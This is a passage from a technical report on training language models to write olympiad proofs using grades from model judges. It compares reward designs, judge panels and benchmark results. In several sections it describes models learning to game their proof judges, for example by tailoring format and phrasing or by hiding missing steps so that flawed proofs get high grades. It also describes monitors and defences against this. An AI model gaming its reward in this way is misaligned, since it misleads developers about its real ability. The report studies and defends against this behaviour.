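The solution falsely accepted in that run was openly incomplete. The task was to find all functions satisfying an equation, and the solution listed two proved results and included an admission that it lacked a proof of the final step. The grader accepted this text in six of 20 new checks, but in none of 20 when the admission was removed. It had apparently checked whether the two results were true, but not whether they solved the problem.

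QED-Nano's review describes a similar case on an inequality from IMO-ProofBench. The evaluator gave the model's single attempt 6 points but gave the scaffold's proof 0. The scaffold's proof relies on arctanh being convex between −1 and 1, which is false for negative values, and it justifies the claim by presenting the first derivative as the second. The scaffold's own check apparently missed the mistake.

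A grader that matches human scores well can still be the wrong choice for a search. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* uses a deliberately strict grader that accepts 17% of inadequate solutions (those worth 5 points or less), compared with 32% for ProofAutoGrader. The strict grader assigns the same broad grade as people only 28% of the time, compared with 59% for ProofAutoGrader. Showing it some of the pipeline's earlier attempts raised its agreement with people to 50%, but it also accepted more inadequate solutions (27%), and the pipeline seemed to work less well.

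The paper also argues that reading a flawed proof impairs a model's judgment of the claims inside it. In its test, the model tried to prove or disprove 73 claims from attempted proofs, first seeing only the claim, then also seeing the original problem and two earlier drafts. The grader accepted 30 results the first time and 25 the second. The paper emphasises that 20 of the 30 initial successes failed the second time, but 15 other claims succeeded only then, so much of the difference could be chance. The grader also decided what counted as success, which weakens a test of how graders go wrong. The evidence that wells exist is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

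### Signals to monitor

After M2, MiniMax built a dashboard with nine signals to detect when the training score rises without a gain in ability. MiniMax gives no thresholds and little guidance on how to read each signal. The table gives the most likely reading of a change in each signal, along with harmless explanations for the same change.

| Signal | What it could show | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
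| Growing gap between training and evaluation scores | The model is learning the training judge's preferences | It has memorised some training problems |
| Grades bunching at two extremes | One form of writing gets high grades almost regardless of content | Many olympiad problems are either solved or not |
| Longer proofs or reasoning | More text is covering the scheme without more mathematics | The model is attempting harder arguments |
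| Scores on proofs and other tasks moving apart | Only the grades that depend on the proof judge are rising | Proof writing is improving faster |
| The same headings everywhere | The model is copying the look of a reference solution | A clear layout helps readers |
| The same opening phrases | The writing is narrowing towards one judge's taste | Training reinforced a chance habit |
| Changes in how often the reasoning says "Wait" | The model has stopped checking itself, or only imitates checking | It needs fewer corrections |
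| More phrases such as "it can be shown" | Hard steps are disappearing from the proofs | The omitted steps are routine |
| A combined hacking score | Several symptoms are appearing together | The weighting exaggerates one of them |

MiniMax also recommends watching how often judges disagree. If one judge's grades keep rising while another's stay flat, the model may be adapting to the first judge.

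The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the model's parameters, is another possible signal. It increased when the hacking began in the GSM8K experiment. Tracking it adds almost no overhead, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the norm could mislead if the judge has a weakness that gives stable high scores.

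All of these signals are indirect, and MiniMax assembled its dashboard only after the M2 problem occurred, so nobody knows how early it would have revealed the problem. The most direct check is to have people grade a random sample of recent rollouts without seeing the judge's grades. The sample has to be fairly large. At M2's rates, a sample of 50 proofs would contain one or two bad proofs with high grades at the start of training and about four at the end, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. A sample of 200 would contain about 6 at the start and 16 at the end. At the pace of Yang and colleagues' annotators, grading 200 contest proofs would take about 21 hours.

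## Making the grade harder to exploit

Monitoring detects exploitation only after it has begun. After M2 learned to tailor its proofs to its single judge, MiniMax also rebuilt the reward so that its next model, M3, had fewer ways to earn a high grade with a bad proof. MiniMax published the design in June 2026. Other developers have used larger panels of judges, withheld partial credit from failed proofs or retrained the verifier during the run. Most of these defences also cause some valid proofs to lose credit.

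### The four layers of M3's reward

Each proof that M3 wrote in training went through four layers before it received a reward.

| Layer | What happens | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | A program gives 0 to proofs that are far too long or that contain raw reasoning in place of a finished argument | Rewards for malformed output | Valid proofs that happen to be very long |
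| Rewriting | A model converts the proof into a standard format | Rewards for headings, stock openings and other style | An extra model call, and a risk of changing the mathematics |
| Judging | Two models grade the proof in three configurations, with and without a grading scheme | Tricks that work on only one judge | Three judge calls per proof |
| Lowest grade | The lowest of the three grades becomes the reward | Bad proofs that fool only some of the judges | Valid proofs that one judge misreads |

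A proof that breaks a rule skips the other layers, which saves money. A confident tone also has no effect on the rules. But they catch only failures that the developer already knows about, and the length rule's usefulness depends on its limit. M2's proofs grew to about 10,000 characters, so a limit of 15,000 would have stopped few of them.

Rewriting removes M2's "Step" headings and repeated openings. It would also remove the rows of hyphens that helped Mahdavi and colleagues judge many proofs correctly without reading the mathematics.

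However, the model that rewrites a proof can also repair it. A capable model asked to tidy up Proof B, the solution to the divisibility problem that never counts the odd parts, might add "because there are only n odd parts". The judges would then see a complete proof, and the reward would go to the original, which lacks the count. The rewriter can also create a gap by dropping a condition that a valid proof needs. A developer can test for both errors by having the model rewrite some proofs with known gaps and some valid ones, then checking that the known gaps remain and no new ones appear.

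In the judging layer, the grade given without a marking scheme guards against proofs that merely match the scheme's checkpoints. Using two models makes training less likely to drift towards one model's grading biases.

### The lowest grade and the average

In this made-up example, three judges grade two proofs of the same problem. One proof is polished, but its hard step is asserted without proof. The other is unfinished, with a note marking where it stops.

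| Proof | Model A with scheme | Model B with scheme | Model A without scheme | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, hard step missing | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Unfinished but honest | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.4 |

If these are the only two rollouts, training on the average grade encourages the polished proof, while training on the lowest grade encourages the unfinished one. Using the lowest grade works better here because the one harsh judge was right.

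The harsh judge could also be wrong. For example, it might apply the scheme literally to Proof C, the valid induction argument, and mark it down while the other two give it 0.9. The rule treats justified and mistaken objections alike. Taking the median would correct Proof C's grade, but it would also give the polished proof 0.9.

### Are false accepts the right priority?

MiniMax says that for long and stable training, reducing how often a judge accepts wrong proofs matters more than improving its average accuracy, even if the judge then rejects more correct ones. It reached this view after judges that looked accurate on fixed tests turned out to be unstable in training.

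Two hypothetical judges illustrate when the claim holds. The balanced judge accepts 90% of valid proofs and 10% of invalid ones, while the strict judge accepts 50% of valid proofs and 1% of invalid ones.

| Share of attempts that are valid | Judge | Accuracy | Accepted proofs that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Balanced | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | Strict | 75% | 98% |
| 5% | Balanced | 90% | 32% |
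| 5% | Strict | 97% | 72% |

The strict judge is a much better source of reward on the hard problems, where 5% of attempts are valid. It accepts fewer valid proofs (25 per 1,000 attempts, versus 45), but most of its rewards go to valid proofs. On the easier problems, it rejects half the valid proofs for a small gain. So the claim is right for the problems that developers most want their models to learn, but doubtful for the rest.

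The calculation assumes that every valid proof is equally likely to be rejected. Suppose 80% of valid proofs follow the expected route and 20% follow another. One judge accepts 60% of the valid proofs on each route. A second judge accepts 75% of those on the expected route and none of the others. Both reject 40% of valid proofs overall, so the usual error rates don't distinguish them.

The first judge only slows training, and the model keeps using both routes. With the second judge, each update makes the unusual route rarer. If each update cuts that route's odds by 10%, its share of the valid proofs falls from 20% to about 1% after 30 updates. The judge then appears to have improved, since it rejects only about 25% of the valid proofs, but the rate has fallen because the model has almost stopped using the route that the judge rejects more often.

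Taking the lowest grade makes this second pattern more likely, because a valid proof by an unforeseen route then needs a high grade from every judge that uses the scheme. MiniMax accepts this in principle, saying that the space the model can optimise should stay narrow. It bases this choice on its experience with M2 and M3, but did not count the unusual valid proofs that were lost as a result.

### NVIDIA's unanimous panel

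*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of this trade-off, from a system that NVIDIA entered in IMO 2026. The system used its panel of judges to decide when to stop a search at test time, not to supply the reward in training.

The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA started from the general release and trained two more versions, an imitation specialist through supervised fine-tuning and a reinforcement specialist through graded rewards. The two specialists formed the panel. Each graded a proof eight times as 0, 0.5 or 1, without a reference solution, and the panel accepted the proof only if all 16 grades were 1.

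Moshkov and colleagues then audited 300 proofs from a search on 30 problems. These were the 25 proofs that the panel had accepted and 275 that it had not, drawn from across the range of scores. A jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored each proof from 0 to 7. If the scores were within two points of each other, the lowest counted. Otherwise, the three models graded the proof again after seeing each other's assessments, and the lowest new score counted. A proof was considered valid only if its final score was 7.

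The published percentages imply that the jury found 123 proofs valid and 177 invalid, which gives the counts in the last column.

| Grades of 1 needed to accept | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Accepted proofs that are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 56 of 151 |
| Reinforcement specialist, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 22 of 66 |
| Imitation specialist, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 8 of 46 |
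| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 45 of 130 |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 30 of 80 |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 2 of 25 |
| All three models, 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% | 2 of 23 |

The unanimous panel accepted very few invalid proofs, but it rejected four fifths of the valid ones. Allowing just two dissenting grades raised the false accept rate to 17%. The panel's advantage looks largest next to the reinforcement specialist's rate of 12.4%, but the imitation specialist alone reached 4.5% with half as many grades. A fairer comparison would give the imitation specialist 16 grades too.

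These rates also depend on the sample, which contains unusually many hard, high-scoring proofs. They are useful for comparing the rules, but not for estimating how often the panel errs on all the proofs in a search. The jury consists of language models, so its verdicts may also be wrong. One of the two false accepts scored 6 for a minor slip, so only the other was seriously wrong.

NVIDIA could tolerate so many false rejects because the panel was guiding a search. A rejected proof keeps its high average score, so the system can still revise it, or submit it if the panel never accepts anything. But a false accept ends the search for that problem with a wrong proof.

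A rejected proof gets no such second chance in training. Suppose that 5% of attempts at a problem are valid and the model makes 16. A judge that accepts 90% of valid proofs will accept at least one about 52% of the time. For a judge that accepts only 19%, as the unanimous panel did in the audit, the figure is 14%, so the model would have no valid proof to learn from on most problems this hard. The panel would also need a lot of compute. NVIDIA's training batches contained 2,048 proofs, so grading each one 16 times would take almost 33,000 gradings per batch. Moshkov and colleagues largely followed the DeepSeekMath-V2 design for their own training reward.

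### Why more votes stop helping

If a valid proof passes each of 16 independent judgments with probability 0.98, it passes all of them with probability

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72.

If all 16 judgments must accept a proof, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of valid proofs each time becomes a panel that rejects 28% of them. If each judgment accepts a valid proof with probability 0.90, only 19% of valid proofs get through. By the same arithmetic, unanimity looks extremely safe against invalid proofs, since one that passes each judgment half the time would pass all 16 only once in 65,536 tries.

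Judgments aren't independent when the judges miss the same errors. Suppose that 1% of invalid proofs contain an error that none of the judges can recognise, and that each judgment has an independent 50% chance of accepting any other invalid proof. One judgment accepts 50.5% of the invalid proofs. If sixteen judgments must all accept a proof, about 1% of the invalid proofs still pass, and requiring a thousand barely changes that figure.

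NVIDIA's audit contains signs of such blind spots. The general model accepted 31.6% of all the invalid proofs, but six of the eight that the imitation specialist had accepted. The reinforcement specialist accepted 12.4% of all the invalid proofs and two of those eight. Eight proofs is a small sample, but the results suggest that when one version accepts an invalid proof, the others are more likely to accept it too. This is unsurprising, since all three versions come from the same model.

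The two invalid proofs that passed the panel got full marks in all 24 judgments. One falsely assumed that the columns of a grid could be rearranged without loss of generality. A counterexample refutes its conclusion, and the jury gave it 0. More votes from the same three models would not have caught the error, but models from other companies did, which is a good argument for MiniMax's use of two different judges.

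Models from different companies can still make the same mistake. NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42 points at IMO 2026, but its own verifiers and the jury both estimated about 32. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the whole difference to Problems 3 and 6, on which the official graders gave one point each.

Dependence between judgments also affects which valid proofs are rejected, and how many. If 98% of valid proofs pass every judgment and 2% never pass, unanimity rejects only 2% of them, but it always rejects the same ones. In the audit, the two specialists agreed on 23 valid proofs, whereas independent specialists with the same acceptance rates would have agreed on about 14. Unanimity therefore rejects fewer valid proofs than the simple formula predicts, but the ones it rejects are more likely to belong to a particular type, a pattern that drives an unusual method out of training.

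### Checking an objection before it counts

Under the lowest-grade rule, one mistaken objection can give a valid proof a low grade. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) avoids this by having a validator check each proposed error, up to 30 times in one experiment. The method splits a proof into progressively smaller pieces and asks a model to propose errors in each. Finer splitting improved the results at first, but the gains levelled off. The method can also be added to existing judges, including ones in which several models debate a proof.

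The idea is close to DeepSeek's meta-verification, and it too can't catch an error that nobody reported. It would help with Proof C, because a judge that rejected the induction would have to name an error, and a competent validator would find none. Each objection requires extra calls.

### No credit for reasoning unless the proof is correct

A judge can also give separate grades for whether a proof is correct and how good its reasoning is. In *H2R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) use a gate to stop the reasoning grade from rewarding failed proofs. They trained small models on exam problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. During training, they gave the models solutions to the first two parts as hints.

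o3-mini compares each response with a human solution. It returns c, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and p, a grade from 1 to 5 for the quality of the reasoning. The reward is

R = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if c = 1, and R = 0 if c = 0.

A correct proof with p = 2 receives 0.8, while an incorrect one receives 0, however convincing it sounds. This prevents a model from getting credit by copying the conclusion from the problem statement and padding the response with invalid steps that look like reasoning.

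Tu and colleagues tested the gate by weakening it and by removing it. The test set had 46 problems.

| Version | Incorrect responses with p of at least 3 | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 0% | 45.7% |
| Softened gate, with some credit for incorrect responses | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| No gate | 34.2% | 39.1% |

The results are better with the gate, but the first and last rows differ by only three problems. In another part of the study, three training runs with the same settings solved 11, 15 and 16 problems, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 0% probably follows from the gate, which cancels the credit for those responses. o3-mini, which had supplied the rewards, was also the main judge of the test answers.

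The gate's drawback is the loss of partial credit. The study sampled only two responses per problem. If the version without a gate used the same weights, an incorrect response could earn at most 0.4 and a correct one at least 0.7, so the correct one would score higher with or without the gate. The gate would then matter only when both responses are incorrect. In that case it stops training from reinforcing whichever response reads better, but the pair also provides no training signal, even if one response made real progress.

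The gate is also only as reliable as c. If o3-mini wrongly marks a proof as correct, the proof earns at least 0.7.

### Retraining the verifier

A fixed judge can become less reliable as the proof writer changes. This happened to the classifiers in Milikic and colleagues' experiments with Lean. Shao and colleagues retrain their verifier on new proofs to try to prevent this.

In the invented example, the judge came to accept about 30% of invalid proofs because half of them were written in a style it accepted 60% of the time. If retraining cut that 60% to 5%, the overall rate would fall to 3%, and invalid proofs in that style would rarely be rewarded.

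The judge can't supply the new labels, because it would label most of the bad proofs in that style as good. MiniMax's Verifier Expert would not solve this problem, because it learned from the same verdicts that had served as rewards. MiniMax also couldn't retrain the other companies' models that it used as judges, though it could replace them with newer ones.

Retraining the verifier also makes the training score harder to interpret. If the average grade rises after the verifier changes, the proofs may be better or the new verifier may be more lenient. A developer can distinguish these cases by running every version of the verifier on the same set of human-graded proofs. That set should include examples of tricks that earlier versions learned to catch, in case a later version misses them.

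### Human spot checks

Human reviewers can catch errors that all the judges miss. Sending them the proofs on which the judges disagree settles difficult cases, but they also need a random sample of the proofs that every judge accepted, because judges with a shared blind spot will accept the same flawed proof.

If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 50 randomly chosen accepted proofs, probably fewer than 6% of all accepted proofs are wrong. They would need to repeat the check during the run, since a clean sample at step 20 is poor evidence about step 100. They would also have to read some rejected proofs, especially ones that take an unusual route, to see whether the judges are rejecting correct ones.

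Tu and colleagues did a check of this kind after training. Two of them marked 25 responses together without seeing o3-mini's grades. They agreed with o3-mini on 19 of 20 randomly chosen responses, and on four of the five where o3-mini and GPT-4o had disagreed. With only 20 responses in the random sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 76% to 99%.

### Which defences have been tested

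Of these defences, researchers have tested only the gate by training models with and without it, and that test was small. In its audit, NVIDIA removed judges and loosened the voting rule, but applied each version to the same finished proofs. The audit therefore shows how each version grades proofs, but not how a proof-writing model would adapt to it.

The work with Lean is the closest test of using a second judge in training. The model learned more when a second predictor also had to accept each proof. This supports requiring two judges to agree, though the second predictor worked differently from the first and the proofs were formal.

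The support for the four layers of M3's reward comes from MiniMax's experience. M3 differs from M2 in its base model as well as its reward, so a better result for M3 can't be credited to any one layer. The support for retraining the verifier and for spot checks also comes mostly from practice. Fixed judges get worse during training, and people catch errors that models share.

A proper test would be to train several copies of one model, each with a different layer missing, and have people grade the final proofs without knowing which copy wrote them. Rewriting would be the most useful layer to test first, because it is the only one that can turn an invalid proof into a valid one before any judge reads it.

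## Whether graded rewards yield better proofs

Few developers have trained copies of one model with and without graded rewards. Most of the evidence that such rewards improve proofs comes from finished systems, whose scores mix four sources of gain:

- what the base model could already do,
- imitation of a stronger model's proofs,
- training on proof grades,
- search at test time.

Search can account for a large part of a gold-medal score, so the most useful reports give a score after each stage.

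### QED-Nano, stage by stage

Qu and colleagues report such scores for QED-Nano. The table shows percentages. The proof scores are averages over three attempts at each problem, with the reported error in brackets.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 20.4 (2.6) | 19.5 (0.9) | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 (2.9) | 33.3 (0.5) | 57.5 |
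| After graded rewards | 40.0 (0.6) | 44.9 (3.4) | 67.5 |
| With search | 56.9 (5.9) | 62.6 (4.0) | 76.5 |

On IMO-ProofBench, imitation added 19.1 points and graded rewards added only 0.5. On ProofBench, imitation added 13.8 points and graded rewards added 11.6. Search added about 17 points on both benchmarks, using about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

If the numbers in brackets are standard errors, the gain of 0.5 has a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gain could plausibly lie between −5 and +6. The gain of 11.6 has a standard error of about 3.4 points and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two gains is about two and a half times its standard error, so it probably needs an explanation other than chance.

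The imitation score on IMO-ProofBench may be a little too high, because Qu and colleagues chose the imitation data based on its results on that benchmark. Selecting this way usually inflates the chosen version's score, which makes the later gain look smaller than it is.

The 11.6-point gain on ProofBench may also be overstated. In a separate test of learning rates, an imitation-trained version scored 2.85 out of 7 on 75 ProofBench problems, or about 41% with an error of 5 points, compared with 33.3% in the table. The two tests may have used different problems, but if 41% is more accurate, graded rewards added only about 4 points.

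ProofBench is also closer to the training reward. The training schemes follow its three-part format, and the training judge used a strict version of its grading instructions, so some of the gain there could come from writing proofs that suit this kind of grading. But graded rewards also added 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench, and writing proofs to suit the grader can't explain that gain because only the final answer counts there.

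Finishing more responses might explain part of this result. Reinforcement learning curbed the sharp growth in response length that imitation had caused, and a response that never ends has no answer to grade. But finishing more often should have helped on IMO-ProofBench too, so it can't be the full explanation.

The most direct evidence for graded rewards in this project comes from a run in which Qu and colleagues applied them to Qwen3-4B-Thinking without first training it to imitate a stronger model's proofs. The model's scores rose on both proof benchmarks, and imitation can't explain the gain. However, Qu and colleagues show the scores as curves without stating the gains, and they still found that imitation gave a better starting point for the rewards.

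Gemini 3 Pro wrote the grading schemes for training and also graded the tests. If it gives too much credit to some kind of step, that step could be over-rewarded in both training and testing. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the training judge was a different model and the human evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini. But the evaluator compared only the starting model, QED-Nano with and without search, and Nomos-1, leaving out the imitation-only version needed to show what graded rewards changed.

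QED-Nano ended up writing better proofs than GPT-OSS-20B, the model that judged its proofs in training. As a proof writer, GPT-OSS-20B scores 38.3% on IMO-ProofBench and 38.4% on ProofBench, so QED-Nano is about level with it on one benchmark and ahead on the other. Apparently a judge doesn't have to be the better mathematician, as one would hope if checking a proof is easier than finding one.

The table has no row for search with the imitation-only version, so it can't show whether graded rewards made search more productive. The effect of search also varies by model, so one can't subtract a fixed amount for it. When Qu and colleagues tried DeepSeekMath-V2's search method on IMO-AnswerBench, it raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 61.5% to 69.8% but lowered QED-Nano's from 66.3% to 58.3%. The method rejects loosely argued solutions even when their answers are right, and the more rigorous-looking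 replacements were sometimes wrong.

### SU-01 and the hard half of the benchmark

Li and colleagues report scores for SU-01 after every stage, including the stage with answer rewards that came before the proof grades.

| Stage | IMO-AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
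| After answer rewards | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After proof grades | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With search | – | 91.0% | 49.5% |

Answer rewards raised SU-01's proof scores by 19 points on the basic problems and 10 on the advanced ones. This suggests that answer checks can teach a model something about proof. SU-01 had already learned by imitation to write careful proofs, and answer rewards may then have made it better at finding the ideas for them.

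The proof grades barely changed the score on basic problems but raised it by 12.9 points on advanced ones. This is expected, since a model that already solves most basic problems has less room to improve on them.

The gain on the advanced half of the benchmark is encouraging, but a good deal of it could be luck. The score rose from 53 points to 80, equivalent to about four complete proofs. The scores seem to come from one proof per problem, because each half is worth 210 points and every percentage in the two proof columns matches a whole number of points. If two equally good models typically differ by 3 points on a problem, their totals over 30 problems would typically differ by about 16 points by chance alone.

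Besides changing the reward, the stage also added repair tasks, replayed rare successes and trained for 104 more steps. Li and colleagues didn't run a version that used answer rewards for those steps, so no comparison isolates the effect of the proof grades.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2, trained without proof grades

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, the same size as SU-01. It learned proofs by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which produced 816,000 examples for 98,000 problems. About half of the examples were proofs and half were checks of proofs.

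The reinforcement learning stages that followed covered instruction-following, science questions, tool use, long documents and programming. None involved grading proofs, though one used a model to score responses to general requests, which may have included some mathematics.

Another stage, called on-policy distillation, had the model write text while a teacher model assessed each token. The training signal for a token is

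log p(teacher) − log p(student),

where each p is the probability that model gives the token. It is positive when the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does. For mathematics, the teacher was the model's own earlier version, saved straight after imitation. This stage could restore mathematical skill lost in the meantime, but it brought in no judgment of whether a proof was valid.

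Nemotron-Cascade 2 is therefore a useful comparison for SU-01. Li and colleagues tested both on IMO-ProofBench:

| Model | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 77.1% | 28.6% |
| SU-01 before proof grades | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| SU-01 after proof grades | 77.1% | 38.1% |

Before it was trained with proof grades, SU-01 scored about the same as the model that was never trained with them. Afterwards it scored higher, but only on the advanced problems. This supports the idea that proof grades help most with hard problems, although the models had different starting points and very different amounts of training data. Comparing scores across reports doesn't help, because reports can differ widely on the same model. NVIDIA reports 72.9% for Nemotron-Cascade 2 on the whole benchmark, 20 points more than Li and colleagues found.

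A model can also benefit from graded rewards indirectly, by imitating a model trained with them. Nemotron-Cascade 2 learned from DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which, according to Li and colleagues, was trained with proof rewards in the style of DeepSeekMath-V2. SU-01 learned from the same teacher, and QED-Nano learned from DeepSeekMath-V2. Nemotron-Cascade 2 therefore shows that a model can write strong proofs without proof grades in its own training, but not that its teacher could have done so.

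### Contest results

The best-known results come from contests.

| System | Contest scores | Proof grades in its training | Who graded the contest proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | IMO 2025: 5 of 6 problems; Putnam 2024: 118/120 | Yes | Mathematical experts |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025: 35/42; USAMO 2026: 35/42 | Yes | Human experts |
| MiniMax M3 | IMO 2025: 35/42; USAMO 2026: 36/42 | Yes | Not named in the abstract |
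| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | IMO 2025: 35/42 | No | A co-author, and a model for one problem |
| NVIDIA's IMO 2026 system | IMO 2026: 30/42 | In one of its three models | Official IMO graders |

Results from the 2025 IMO don't show whether training with proof grades works better, because systems trained with and without them scored 35 points. That is the value of five complete solutions and was the gold-medal threshold that year. DeepSeekMath-V2, SU-01 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 all failed to solve Problem 6.

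Nemotron-Cascade 2's total is the least reliable. A co-author who won an IMO gold medal in 2015 graded five problems. The solution to Problem 2 was such a long calculation that the team had it graded by a language model, which gave it 7 points. QED-Nano's long calculation for the same problem also got 7 points from a model, but a human gave it 0. If a human did the same with Nemotron-Cascade 2's proof, its total would be 28.

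Shao and colleagues used a very large search to get DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results. The search began with 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times. In every later round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight criticisms of it, and wrote 512 revisions. Over the full 16 rounds, it could produce around 8,000 proofs of one problem. If every revision were also checked 64 times, the search would need about half a million checks.

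Besides the IMO and Putnam scores in the table, the system earned 73.8% of the points at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. Its Putnam score of 118 beat that year's best human score of 90. But the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so graded rewards could have helped it in either role, and Shao and colleagues don't report how well it performed before this training.

DeepSeek also tested DeepSeekMath-V2 without search, on 91 problems at the level of China's national league. It beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five branches of mathematics tested. But DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to score well with it. Qu and colleagues ran a fairer test with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 57.9% on IMO-ProofBench and 60.6% on ProofBench. These scores confirm that it writes strong proofs, but they don't show which stage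 of its training made it strong.

MiniMax obtained both of its scores for M3 using MaxProof, a search method that develops a population of proofs and picks one by tournament. The scores don't measure how well M3 writes proofs in a single attempt, so they can't by themselves support a claim about the reward.

SU-01's results show how much scores can depend on search. Its single attempts earned 21 points at IMO 2025 and 15 at USAMO 2026, and search raised both totals to 35. On three USAMO problems, search raised scores of 0, 0 and 1 to full marks. Some of the improvement could come from the grading, because an automatic grader scored the single attempts and human experts scored the results with search. However, the change of grader is unlikely to explain gains of 14 and 20 points.

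### NVIDIA's comparison from one starting point

Moshkov and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Their specialist models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning both started from the general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which avoids the effects of training order that complicate comparisons in QED-Nano and SU-01.

Imitation training used about 415,000 examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, including proofs, revisions and checks. Reinforcement learning used 9,597 problems that the starting model solved in one to three of four attempts. The reward was the proof's grade alone, without DeepSeekMath-V2's extra reward for accurate self-assessment.

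Each model then ran its own search on 30 development problems for up to eight rounds, writing 128 proofs per round and checking them itself. The jury of three outside models scored the results out of 210. The table gives the number of problems with an accepted proof in brackets, and the scores in every row except the last count only those problems.

| Point in the search | General release | Reinforcement specialist | Imitation specialist |
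|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) |
| Round 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) |
| Round 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) |
| Best proof for every problem | 162 | 180 | 165 |

The reinforcement specialist finished 18 points ahead of the general release and 15 ahead of the imitation specialist. Eighteen points is less than three complete proofs are worth. Of those 18 points, 11 came from problems on which neither model had an accepted proof but the reinforcement specialist's best attempts scored higher.

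The imitation specialist's strong first round looks like evidence that it wrote better proofs, but the scores also depend on which proofs each model accepted. Moshkov and colleagues made a second comparison in which the reinforcement specialist checked everyone's first-round proofs. In that test, the order reversed:

| Proofs written per problem | Tokens used for writing | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury score, best proof for every problem |
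|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement specialist, 128 | 0.76 billion | 13 | 135 |
| Imitation specialist, 64 | 0.80 billion | 7 | 121 |
| Imitation specialist, 128 | 1.60 billion | 11 | 127 |

With roughly equal numbers of tokens, the reinforcement specialist led by 14 points. Choosing among its own proofs may have given it an advantage, and this comparison used more varied prompts than the first. Still, the early lead in the first table may reflect the imitation specialist's checking as much as its writing.

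Moshkov and colleagues chose the 30 problems using a preliminary run of the general release, which had failed to solve ten of them. This complicates the comparison with that model, because selecting problems it had just failed makes other models look better. The general release later had accepted proofs for 23 of the 30, so it must have proved at least three of the ten it had failed earlier.

A separate evaluation on 133 olympiad and university competition problems avoids this selection. GPT-5.5 graded the reinforcement specialist's proofs as training progressed, and the scores rose quickly along with the training reward. This is evidence that the specialist's proof writing really improved, at least by the standards of a judge from another company. Moshkov and colleagues plot the gain but don't state its size.

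The system's 30 points at IMO 2026, where the gold-medal line was 29, are the most trustworthy contest result here because official graders scored the proofs. But the system combined all three models, so we can't tell from the medal how much graded rewards contributed. On the development problems, the combination scored 188, eight points more than the reinforcement specialist alone, though with a different budget.

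More computing had an uneven effect. The system had all six of its submissions after about 1,460 GPU-hours, and the full contest run used almost 4,800. When the team let it continue after the contest, it found a better proof of Problem 6 after more than eight hours but didn't improve on Problem 3. Independent mathematicians gave the new proof 4 points out of 7, against 1 for the submitted one.

### New proofs or more frequent ones

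A model could score higher because it can now prove things it never could before, or because it succeeds more often on problems that were already within reach. If a model proves a problem with probability p in each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose training raises p from 0.5% to 5% on some hard problem.

| Attempts | Chance before training | Chance after training |
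|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 16 | 8% | 56% |
| 128 | 47% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

The improvement would be tenfold on a test that allows one attempt, but almost zero on a test that allows 1,000. The trained model would have a new ability only if the untrained model's chance of success on each attempt, p, had been zero, so that it failed however often it tried.

GRPO can only strengthen something the model has already written, which suggests that training makes the model succeed more often. Both Qu and colleagues and Moshkov and colleagues also removed the problems on which every attempt had failed. But small improvements can add up. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the proof once in about 1,000 attempts. Raising each step to 80% makes that about one in nine. The chance of getting at least one complete proof in 100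 attempts then rises from about 9% to more than 99.9%.

NVIDIA's results are consistent with this. After eight rounds of search, the general release had proofs accepted for 23 problems, the same number as the reinforcement specialist. Search recovered most of what training had added, though the general release's final score was still lower. Search with feedback differs from repeated independent attempts, so these results can't establish whether the general release's p was ever zero.

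Each specialist reached problems that the other missed. In the first round, with the reinforcement specialist checking the proofs, 18 problems had an accepted proof from at least one of the two. Both specialists had one for six of these problems, only the reinforcement specialist for seven, and only the imitation specialist for five. Doubling the reinforcement specialist's attempts to 256 recovered just one of those five. Adding 128 attempts by the general release covered no new problems.

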